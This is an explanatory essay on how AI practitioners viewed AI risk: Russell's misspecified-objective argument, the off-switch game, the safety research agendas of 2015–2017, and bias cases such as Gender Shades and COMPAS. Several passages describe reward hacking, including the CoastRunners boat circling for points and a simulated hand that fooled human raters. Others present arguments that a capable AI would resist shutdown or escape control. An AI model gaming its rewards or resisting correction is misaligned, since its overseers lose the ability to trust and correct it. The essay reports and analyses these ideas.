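The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought talk of dangerous AI was closer to religion than to engineering. In *The Myth Of AI*, an essay published on the website Edge in November 2014, he asked readers to imagine cheap flying robots that kill people. He argued that it hardly matters whether terrorists, bored teenagers or an algorithm directs them, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He wanted society to concentrate on controlling that part.

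Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, replied that the danger lay in the quality of the decisions. In the standard design, a person writes an objective that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the system picks the actions it expects to produce the highest number. A better system gets higher numbers, but the procedure doesn't check whether the objective matches what people want. Russell thought human values were at best very difficult to pin down, so any objective an engineer writes will leave something out.

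Russell put the consequence mathematically. Suppose that n variables describe the world and the objective depends on only k of them. A system that optimises the objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. The reason is that variables compete. Take a program that controls the lights at a road junction. In each 60-second cycle it gives c seconds to cars and p seconds to people on foot, so

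c + p = 60.

If the objective is to get as many cars through as possible, it depends only on c. The best setting is c = 60 and p = 0, so pedestrians never get to cross. The program gives them no time because every second for pedestrians is taken from the cars, and the objective puts no value on letting pedestrians cross.

The damage grows with the program's ability. Suppose an engineer first sets the lights to 40 seconds for cars and 20 for pedestrians, and a crude program can move the timings by only ten seconds. Pedestrians still get ten. The more capable program, with exactly the same objective, leaves them none. (Russell wrote "often" and not "always", since a variable that does not compete with the objective may stay where it is.)

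At a junction, the engineer would hear complaints within an hour and add pedestrians to the objective. The last step of Russell's argument explains why that might not work with a very capable system. Such a system would act to keep itself running and to acquire computing power and materials, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task", as Russell put it in a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reprinted. Fewer cars get through if somebody switches off the traffic program, so a program that understood this and could prevent the shutdown would have a reason to do so. Russell also answered Lanier's point about actuators by arguing that a system on the internet would already have billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure within reach, so its effects could be irreversible.

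This argument assumes that a system pursues a fixed objective across a wide range of situations and that nobody corrects the objective in time. It does not require the machine to be conscious, and Russell said that "spooky emergent consciousness" was not his concern. It also does not require the machine to hate people or have an evolved urge to dominate, which LeCun found implausible. The argument includes no prediction of when this would happen.

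LeCun disputed the last assumption in a public exchange with Russell on Facebook in 2019. He thought that only a remarkably foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that people would fix faults as they appeared. The two mainly disagreed about whether such fixes would be possible. Engineers can add missing safeguards if machines improve gradually and their mistakes stay small, but not if a serious mistake first appears in a system that can resist correction.

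*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised other doubts. Useful AI might come first as tools that analyse and recommend without acting, which would change the situation before anyone built a powerful agent. A system with a bad objective might also be useless rather than dangerous, for example if it altered its own reward signal and did nothing else. GiveWell still found the risk plausible enough to prepare for, and thought that most critics had responded to a different argument, about angry conscious machines.

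Russell wanted AI researchers to treat control as part of their job, as fusion researchers treat containment. He opposed government regulation of basic research as infeasible and misdirected. He proposed having machines work out people's goals by observing what people do, rather than giving the machines fixed goals. Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* highlighted this idea from his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

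A short calculation shows why this might help. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published it in 2016 as *The Off-Switch Game*. Let U be the value to a person of something a robot is about to do, and suppose that the robot's information leaves U uncertain. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the person decide, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth

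E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative. If U is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting is worth 5. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The result depends on the person judging correctly and on the robot remaining unsure. A robot that was certain of U would gain nothing by waiting, even if it was wrong.

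### A boat race that an agent won without finishing

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the best-known small example of a misspecified objective, meaning one that differs from what the designers want. It describes training a reinforcement learning agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

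The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It steered in a wide circle, timed to reach each target just as it reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later explained the fault as one of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because the goal itself is too distant to learn from. Shaping can change which behaviour is best. There is a way to do it safely, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had proved in 1999, long before Ng and Russell took opposite sides over superintelligence. Give each position s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance already covered along the course, and reward each move from s to s′ by

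γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. If γ is 1, a boat that returns to its starting point has gained and lost the same amount, so circling earns nothing. The targets in the lagoon paid out afresh on every lap.

OpenAI suggested letting the agent copy human players, having people judge its performance, or training it on many racing games so that it learned their usual goal. OpenAI admitted that the last method could also go wrong. An agent that had learned from many games that leaving the road loses only a few points might apply that lesson in a setting where leaving the road had serious consequences.

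The boat's behavior is good evidence for the first part of Russell's argument. Competent researchers chose a measure that looked sensible, and the agent's skill made the result worse, because a clumsy player could not have timed the circles. It is not evidence that a misspecified objective would lead to catastrophe, since the boat was harmless and anyone who watched could see the problem.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

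Russell had compared the danger to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, but these comparisons didn't suggest experiments. Six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed some in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper was about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and its main example was an imaginary robot that cleans an office. They thought that researchers could discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

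The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. This is the problem of negative side effects. Its designers could subtract points for breaking vases, but an office contains countless things that a robot should not break, short-circuit or scratch. A more general solution is to penalise change itself, by subtracting points in proportion to

d(s, s₀),

the difference between the room as it is now and the room as it was at the start. Unfortunately, the robot would then have a reason to stop anybody else from changing the room either. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still avoids that, but standing still is not always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

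The boat's behavior was an example of reward hacking. If the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, it can get the reward by switching off its camera. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. Amodei and colleagues connected this to Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses might be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but if the designers reward it for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

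Sometimes designers know what they want but cannot practically check for it often enough, a problem Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight. The cleaning robot, for example, should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a dropped mobile phone. It could ask its owner about every doubtful case, but the owner would not want to answer hundreds of questions. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a system might use a few careful human judgements to learn which more readily available signs it could rely on, such as a quick "yes, it's clean" or the absence of visible dirt. As a simple first experiment, they proposed giving an agent its reward in only a random 10% of practice runs and seeing whether it learned almost as fast as it would if rewarded in all of them.

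A robot also has to experiment to learn. It should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Experimenting without taking such dangerous actions is called safe exploration, and the usual training methods were bad at it because they chose some actions at random. Random actions do little harm in an Atari game, where the worst result is a lost life. To prevent crashes, engineers had programmed robot helicopters to climb whenever they got too near the ground, an approach that works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong.

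Finally, the robot may be used somewhere unlike the place where it trained, a problem researchers call distributional shift. Methods that suit an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, and a robot that has never encountered a pet might wash one with soap. Some of the six had seen this problem in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings failed on noisy ones while still assigning high confidence to their output. A safe system would need to perform reasonably well in new conditions and detect when it was performing badly.

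Many of these problems were already familiar. Safe exploration had a large literature, and statisticians had long studied distributional shift. This helped the subject, because researchers could work on it without having an opinion on whether AI might end the world. But it also left a gap in the argument, because a method that stops a robot from breaking vases may not work on a system that understands its designers better than they understand it. Amodei and colleagues conceded that such problems might not arise in the simple systems of the day, or that designers could fix them by trial and error. They expected this to become harder as systems grew more complex and acted with less supervision, which was a reasonable extrapolation in 2016.

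### How the view gained standing

By then, the idea that control deserved research had already become respectable, largely because of an open letter. The Future of Life Institute, a small non-profit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015 and released the letter on the 11th, the date on Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER, the first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Thousands more people signed later. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Hinton, Bengio and all three founders of DeepMind, but also LeCun and Etzioni.

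The sceptics could sign the letter because it was mild. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should try to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. One of the letter's strongest statements is "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It contains no mention of extinction or superintelligence, no forecast of human-level AI and no call for a pause or regulation.

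The longer document attached to it, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), went further. It began with unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then distinguished two ways a system can fail its users. It may be built wrongly and not meet its specification, or it may meet a specification that was itself mistaken. Their example of the second was a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can repeatedly empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt. They had support even from Etzioni, who had written with Daniel Weld in the 1990s that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

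Only the last part of the document dealt with very capable systems, including machines that avoid being switched off and the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that few researchers could be confident that the chance of such machines was negligible, though they did not claim that they were likely soon. Experts had been wrong with similar confidence before. In 1956, a year before Sputnik, Britain's Astronomer Royal had called space travel "utter bilge". They argued that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

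It is unclear how many signatories had this last part in mind. GiveWell said it did not know, but argued that either answer was a reason for concern. If the signatories did support research on losing control of AI, that was evidence that the problem was serious. If they did not, they had signed without paying much attention, so the people best placed to examine the problem were not examining it. The second argument is weak. A researcher who signed because of driverless cars may have considered superintelligence carefully and decided that it did not matter.

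The letter immediately led to funding for the kind of research it proposed. On 15 January Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants, as Stop Killer Robots reported. Researchers submitted more than 300 applications, requesting nearly $100 million in total. Some may have applied mainly for the money, so the number of applications does not measure how many researchers were worried, but it shows that many were willing to put their names to such work.

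Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, who had organised its 2008–09 panel, took a middle position. They first published it in January 2015 in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, and expanded it that October in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, an article in the computing profession's main magazine. They thought doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction, and some newspapers reported the article as a rebuttal of the worriers. But they also wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future". Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* quoted this passage.

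According to WinBuzzer, Dietterich and Horvitz divided the risks into five classes: bugs, cybersecurity, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy and socioeconomic impacts. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" is the problem Russell described, in which a system does what somebody told it to do and not what they meant. Shared autonomy concerns the handover of control between a person and a machine, as in a partly automated car. In a video accompanying their article *Rise of Concerns about AI* in Communications of the ACM, Dietterich said that the big challenge was "unknown unknowns", such as a patient with a disease that did not exist when engineers built the diagnostic system. He also asked whether a very small group of people would end up controlling AI and taking all the profits. Dietterich and Horvitz agreed with Ng about how distant the danger was and with Russell about what to do.

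In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. Attendees drew up a list of 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Most concerned matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, but a few were about advanced AI. One was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of what AI could do, since experts did not agree on any. Another was to plan against catastrophic or existential risks (risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss) in proportion to their expected impact.

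Hassabis, Bengio, Sutskever and LeCun were among the signatories. The statement was much more explicit than the 2015 letter, but someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can sign it and then do almost nothing. The 90% rule also measured agreement only among people who had come to a conference on the subject.

In May 2015, Scott Alexander answered Naam by publishing a list of worried researchers on Slate Star Codex. His stated criteria limited the list to professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists in industry, and only those who had made several strong statements about superintelligence arriving fairly soon, about extreme risk from it, or both. The list therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of the field was worried, and neither can Naam's. It does refute the claim that no serious AI researcher took the danger seriously.

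The people on the list held different views about advanced AI. David McAllester, a Chicago professor, thought that fully automated machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and called this "incredibly dangerous". Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, said only that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed them as our heirs. The list also included Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were both dead by then.

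Five years later, in *Book Review* (2020), Alexander called Russell's *Human Compatible* "crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. The book that had previously filled this role, *Superintelligence*, was by a philosopher, Bostrom. Russell had been making the same argument since 2014, so his book is weak evidence of what other scientists thought. The 2016 survey is better evidence because it put his argument to a much wider group of researchers.

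### The separate belief in scaling

Some practitioners saw a further reason for urgency because they suspected that the methods of the time, given far more computing power and data, might lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades or less. Few people said so openly before about 2018, and Shane Legg of DeepMind was unusual in giving dates.

In an interview that Slate Star Codex quoted, Legg predicted a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". He expected the risks to start mattering in practice after that. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster stopped progress. At the end of that year he described his forecast as a lopsided curve with its peak at 2025 and its average at 2028. The average is later because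 progress could be much slower than expected but, with the peak only 14 years away, could not be much faster. Legg published these figures before the ImageNet result, when most of his colleagues considered the subject slightly embarrassing.

In a talk at NIPS in December 2014, Ilya Sutskever, who created the ImageNet network with two others and was later a founder of OpenAI, argued for scaling. He reasoned that neurons can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second, so anything a person can do in that time must take no more than about ten sequential steps. A large network with ten layers should therefore be able to do it too. He said success was guaranteed given a big enough network and enough examples. His argument resembles Ng's one-second rule, though Ng meant his rule as a guide for managers and Sutskever treated his argument as a starting point. In 2018 Sutskever told an audience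 that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the near term.

In May 2018, OpenAI published a measurement that supported such claims. *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated how many calculations went into training the largest AI systems since 2012. It found that the number had doubled about every 3.4 months, a more than tenfold increase each year. The number grew about 300,000 times between the ImageNet network and AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Doubling every two years, as Moore's law would suggest for the power of chips, would have increased it only about seven times. Most of the rise came from using more chips at once and spending more money.

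The measurement covered inputs, so it could not show that intelligence was growing at a similar rate. It was also based on a few exceptional systems. And no company can increase its spending tenfold every year for long. Amodei and Hernandez concluded that the trend might well continue for a few years, so it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than existing ones.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay of March 2019. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This always helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better by a large margin. The lesson was bitter because it made much of the researchers' cleverness irrelevant. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive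 search, which dismayed people who had tried to program in an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton's essay within a week. He pointed out that people had designed the structure of the successful vision networks, including the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. He argued that people were still using their ingenuity, but to design networks instead of features. Brooks was right about that, but Sutton's argument depends only on the weaker claim that designs which benefit from more computing power overtake those that do not. Sutton's essay gives no date for human-level AI and does not mention danger.

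Some researchers believed in both scaling and early work on control, some in only one, and some in neither. Legg, Sutskever and Amodei believed in both. Sutton believed in general methods and growing computing power but thought permanent control was the wrong aim. He expected advanced AI to escape human control, and warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". He wanted laws and institutions that would let people and machines live together.

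Russell thought that control of advanced AI needed research already, but he did not share the belief in scaling. In *Human Compatible* he wrote that human-level AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including real understanding of language, and that his rough estimate of eighty years was more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. When he told a private meeting in Davos in 2015 that superintelligence would probably come within his children's lifetime, a British newspaper reported this as a warning that "sociopathic" robots could overrun humanity within a generation. Dietterich and Horvitz also thought the danger was remote. McAllester refused to give a date and quoted John McCarthy, who had named the field of AI in the 1950s and put human-level machines between five and five hundred years away. McAllester reasoned that if nobody could narrow that range, it was prudent to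 start work now.

### The objection that the work was wasted

Ng's point about Mars was that nobody can do useful safety work on machines whose design is still unknown. GiveWell's more careful version of the objection was that the greatest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the most important work later, when they could see the problem clearly, and make the early efforts redundant.

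The comparison with home insurance shows that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money, but insurance pays out when the house burns down, whereas research on the wrong kind of machine may be worth nothing. The case for early research therefore has to rest on problems that will be much the same whatever the design. Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking is such a problem because it has general causes, rather than resulting from the carelessness of individual designers. For example, a system can never observe its goal directly and has to rely on a measurement of it. The same causes would affect a cleaning robot, a trading program or something nobody had yet invented.

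GiveWell also replied that powerful systems might arrive sooner than expected. It takes years to train researchers and build a field, it argued, so a society that waits until the danger is obvious may have nobody who knows how to deal with it. Some of the work would also be useful straight away, for example in driverless cars. The cost was also low. The two best-known institutes concerned with the problem, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

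Researchers soon showed that they could at least run experiments on these problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by a group at DeepMind, turned several of them into small games on a grid of squares. Each game gave the agent a visible reward and kept a hidden score for what the designers really wanted. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the hidden score fell if it pushed the box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Two leading algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. The DeepMind group said this was to be expected, because the algorithms had no mechanism for dealing with such problems. The games were therefore useful for testing new methods, but researchers learned little from them about the old ones.

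Much stronger evidence came from work on scalable oversight. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an agent without writing a reward. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. But the method could also reward behaviour that only looked right. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the person as if it was holding the ball.

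Christiano and his colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots in the same month that Google's researchers introduced the transformer. OpenAI later adapted the method to large language models and used it to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. At least one piece of early control research was therefore useful for systems that did not exist when it was done, which Ng had thought unlikely.

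Other parts of the programme have had less influence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had also recommended research on how a machine that rewrites itself could prove that its successor was safe, a problem that runs into Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof. MIRI spent years on such questions, but they have had little influence on how companies try to control language models. Penalties for side effects have not mattered much either. The objection was roughly right about work that assumed a particular kind of future machine, but not about work that started from a problem already visible in existing ones.

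Learning from human preferences was a success, but it also made language models far more pleasant to use, which helped create the market that paid for larger ones. Someone who wanted time to solve the control problem could reasonably regret that.

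## The view that the serious harms were already happening

The failures that control researchers studied in the 2010s, such as a boat going round in circles, harmed nobody. Other practitioners were more concerned about systems that already affected people's lives. In Broward County, Florida, officials used a computed risk score to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Police forces used face recognition software to search for suspects. The people affected often did not know that software had been used to assess them, and they had no obvious way to correct its mistakes.

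Practitioners who held this view worried about discrimination, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs. They had the best evidence on discrimination, because anyone with access to a product could measure its errors. Autonomous weapons and mass unemployment were still largely predictions, though they were expected much sooner than superintelligence.

### Gender Shades and the companies' responses

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini worked on an art installation that let people move coloured patterns on a wall by moving their heads. Its commercial face-tracking program did not work reliably for darker-skinned people, so a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate the installation. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* recounts that Buolamwini, who is black, then tried photographs of herself on several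 commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest got her sex wrong.

To find out how general the problem was, Buolamwini needed test photographs with a larger share of darker-skinned people than the standard collections had. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one widely used collection and 86.2% of another. She and Timnit Gebru, a computer vision researcher who had recently moved from Stanford to Microsoft, therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that doctors use to judge the risk of sunburn and skin cancer. The first three types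 counted as lighter and the other three as darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three systems that labelled faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces each system mislabelled.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
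| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women accounted for about a fifth of the portraits but between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the systems were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A company that looked only at the last column might have missed this and thought its product was ready to sell.

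Poor photographs were not the main explanation for the errors. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's system made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The researchers added that skin colour might not be the direct cause either, because it may go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

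The study measured how often programs mistook a person's gender, not whether anyone was harmed. Such mistakes don't send people to prison, and a system that makes many of them could in principle still be good at telling individuals apart. But a US government test of 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 found a similar pattern in identifying individuals, the task that matters to the police. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

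Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017, two months before publication. IBM soon had a new version. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of its Watson AI system, told MIT that the company had been working on it for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had tried to address the questions Buolamwini raised. According to The Mercury News (2018), IBM said it had cut its error rate nearly tenfold. When researchers repeated the original test in August 2018, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had only halved, to about 17%. IBM's own figure of 3.5% counted only the answers in which its system had at least 99% confidence.

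The other two companies improved more. The gap between Microsoft's best and worst groups fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, and the gap for Face++ fell from 33.7 to 3.6. Amazon, which the first study had not examined, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. This suggests that public embarrassment led the companies named in the first study to improve, though the comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how Amazon would have scored in 2017. The speed of the improvement also suggests that the companies could have fixed the problem earlier if they had looked for it.

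Amazon objected that the repeat test confused two products, one that describes faces and one that identifies them. In the spring of 2019, at least 25 AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended the test in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. Amazon paused these sales in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police until there was a federal law on its use, and IBM left the face recognition business. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traced IBM's decision partly to *Gender Shades*.

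Better accuracy did not satisfy everyone, because some objections to face recognition apply even if it works perfectly. Buolamwini and Gebru cited an estimate that American police face recognition networks already covered at least 117 million people. A system that recognises black women more reliably makes the police less likely to arrest one by mistake, but it also makes black women easier to track. To make training data more varied, IBM assembled a collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, but the people in them had not agreed to help train such systems. Joseph Redmon, who created a very popular program for detecting objects in images, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy.

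### Two meanings of a fair risk score

The risk score in Broward County was COMPAS, sold by a company named Northpointe. COMPAS rated defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to reoffend. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014 and looked up which defendants had been arrested for a new crime within two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk.

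ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been scored higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been scored low-risk. COMPAS therefore tended to err against black defendants and in favour of white ones. Its defenders replied that a score meant much the same thing regardless of race. About 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk score went on to reoffend.

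Both sides had their figures right but defined fairness differently. The defenders wanted the score to be calibrated, so that among people rated at a 60% risk, about 60% would reoffend in each group. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, so that a person who would not reoffend had the same chance of a high-risk score in either group. In the autumn of 2016, two papers independently showed that a score generally cannot meet both conditions if the groups reoffend at different rates.

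For example, suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 40 of the 100 in group B. These proportions are called base rates. A tool rates each defendant's risk of reoffending as either 60% or 20%. In both groups, exactly 60% of the defendants rated 60% will reoffend, as will exactly 20% of those rated 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the 60% score | 75 (45 reoffend) | 50 (30 reoffend) |
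| People with the 20% score | 25 (5 reoffend) | 50 (10 reoffend) |
| Non-reoffenders with the 60% score | 30 of 50, or 60% | 20 of 60, or 33% |
| Reoffenders with the 20% score | 5 of 50, or 10% | 10 of 40, or 25% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet a person who will not reoffend is almost twice as likely to get the 60% score in group A as in group B. Group A has a higher rate of reoffending, so a calibrated tool must give that score to more people in it. Four in ten people with that score never reoffend, so group A has more false alarms. It also has fewer people who never reoffend, so each of them is more likely to be a false alarm.

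Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this in a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate and PPV is the proportion of people with the bad score who reoffend. FPR is the proportion of non-reoffenders who get the bad score, and FNR is the proportion of reoffenders who don't. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ.

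Equalizing the error rates creates a different unfairness. If group A had group B's error rates, about 69% of its high scorers would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same score more severely when the defendant came from group A, and a fair score ought to prevent that.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores with any number of levels. All the conditions can hold at once only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Even coming close to meeting them all requires coming close to one of these two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a neural network, a questionnaire or a human judge who estimates risks.

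In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and COMPAS was roughly calibrated, its error rates had to differ between the groups to some extent. Chouldechova showed that if a high score brings a longer sentence, the average extra penalty for people in one group who would not reoffend is the difference in sentence multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With the Broward figures, if high scorers got 12 months and everyone else got nothing, black defendants who would not reoffend would get an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts.

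The theorem does not show that COMPAS was fair. The base rates came from arrests, because there is no record of crimes the police did not notice. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score that accurately predicts arrests will reproduce that bias in court. The theorem also does not determine which kind of fairness to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. Chouldechova thought it was sometimes better to balance the error rates, but she also warned against abandoning such tools because of bad headlines, since the tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do.

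Later work partly reconciled the two conditions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) separated the score from the yes-or-no recommendation based on it, and showed with the COMPAS data that the score can be calibrated while the recommendation has equal error rates. But Chouldechova's formula still applies to the recommendation, so someone would have to defend in court a "high risk" label that means a higher chance of reoffending for one group than for the other.

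### What people in industry and research said

Most people who built commercial systems worked on less serious matters than bail. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 members of 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed 267 people in industry. The respondents included product managers and designers as well as engineers, so they were a broader group than the people this report calls practitioners.

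About half of the people who answered the question said their team had already found a possible fairness problem in its products. Of the rest, 80% suspected their team might have missed some. Yet only 21% said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Many interviewees worked on fairness in their own time. An engineer on an image classification team said the way to learn about a problem was to release the model and see whether "someone raises hell online".

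Teams that wanted to make their systems fairer often lacked the data or knowledge to do it. Customers complained to one team that its image captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but not others. The obvious solution was to add photographs of the missing celebrities, but a developer pointed out that nobody on the team could check them, because nobody knew what famous people from Taiwan looked like. An engineer who worked on automated essay marking needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data, and could not find them without paying someone to mark all the essays first. Another team wanted to check a hiring system for bias but had no record of the applicants' sex or ethnicity. It built a program to guess them from names and internet addresses, but decided that the program was too unreliable to use.

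Academic work on fairness was less helpful than it could have been because it mostly took the training data as given and looked for a better algorithm. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a problem, 73% said they had collected more data. Holstein and colleagues found many of their interviewees through personal contacts and news stories about biased products, so the interviewees probably cared more about fairness than average. The industry as a whole may have given it even lower priority.

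Researchers also considered these harms relevant to their work. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) surveyed 98 AI researchers in 2019, mainly through mailing lists. 83% agreed that oppression and discrimination were a relevant issue in AI research and development, 82% said so of economic inequality, and 42% said so of a threat to humanity's existence. Agreeing that an issue is relevant is a weak claim, since the question did not ask how likely or serious the harms were, and only 22% of the researchers had published at NeurIPS. Still, the large differences suggest that concern about present harms was widespread among researchers by 2019, while concern about extinction was common but contested.

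### Autonomous weapons and Project Maven

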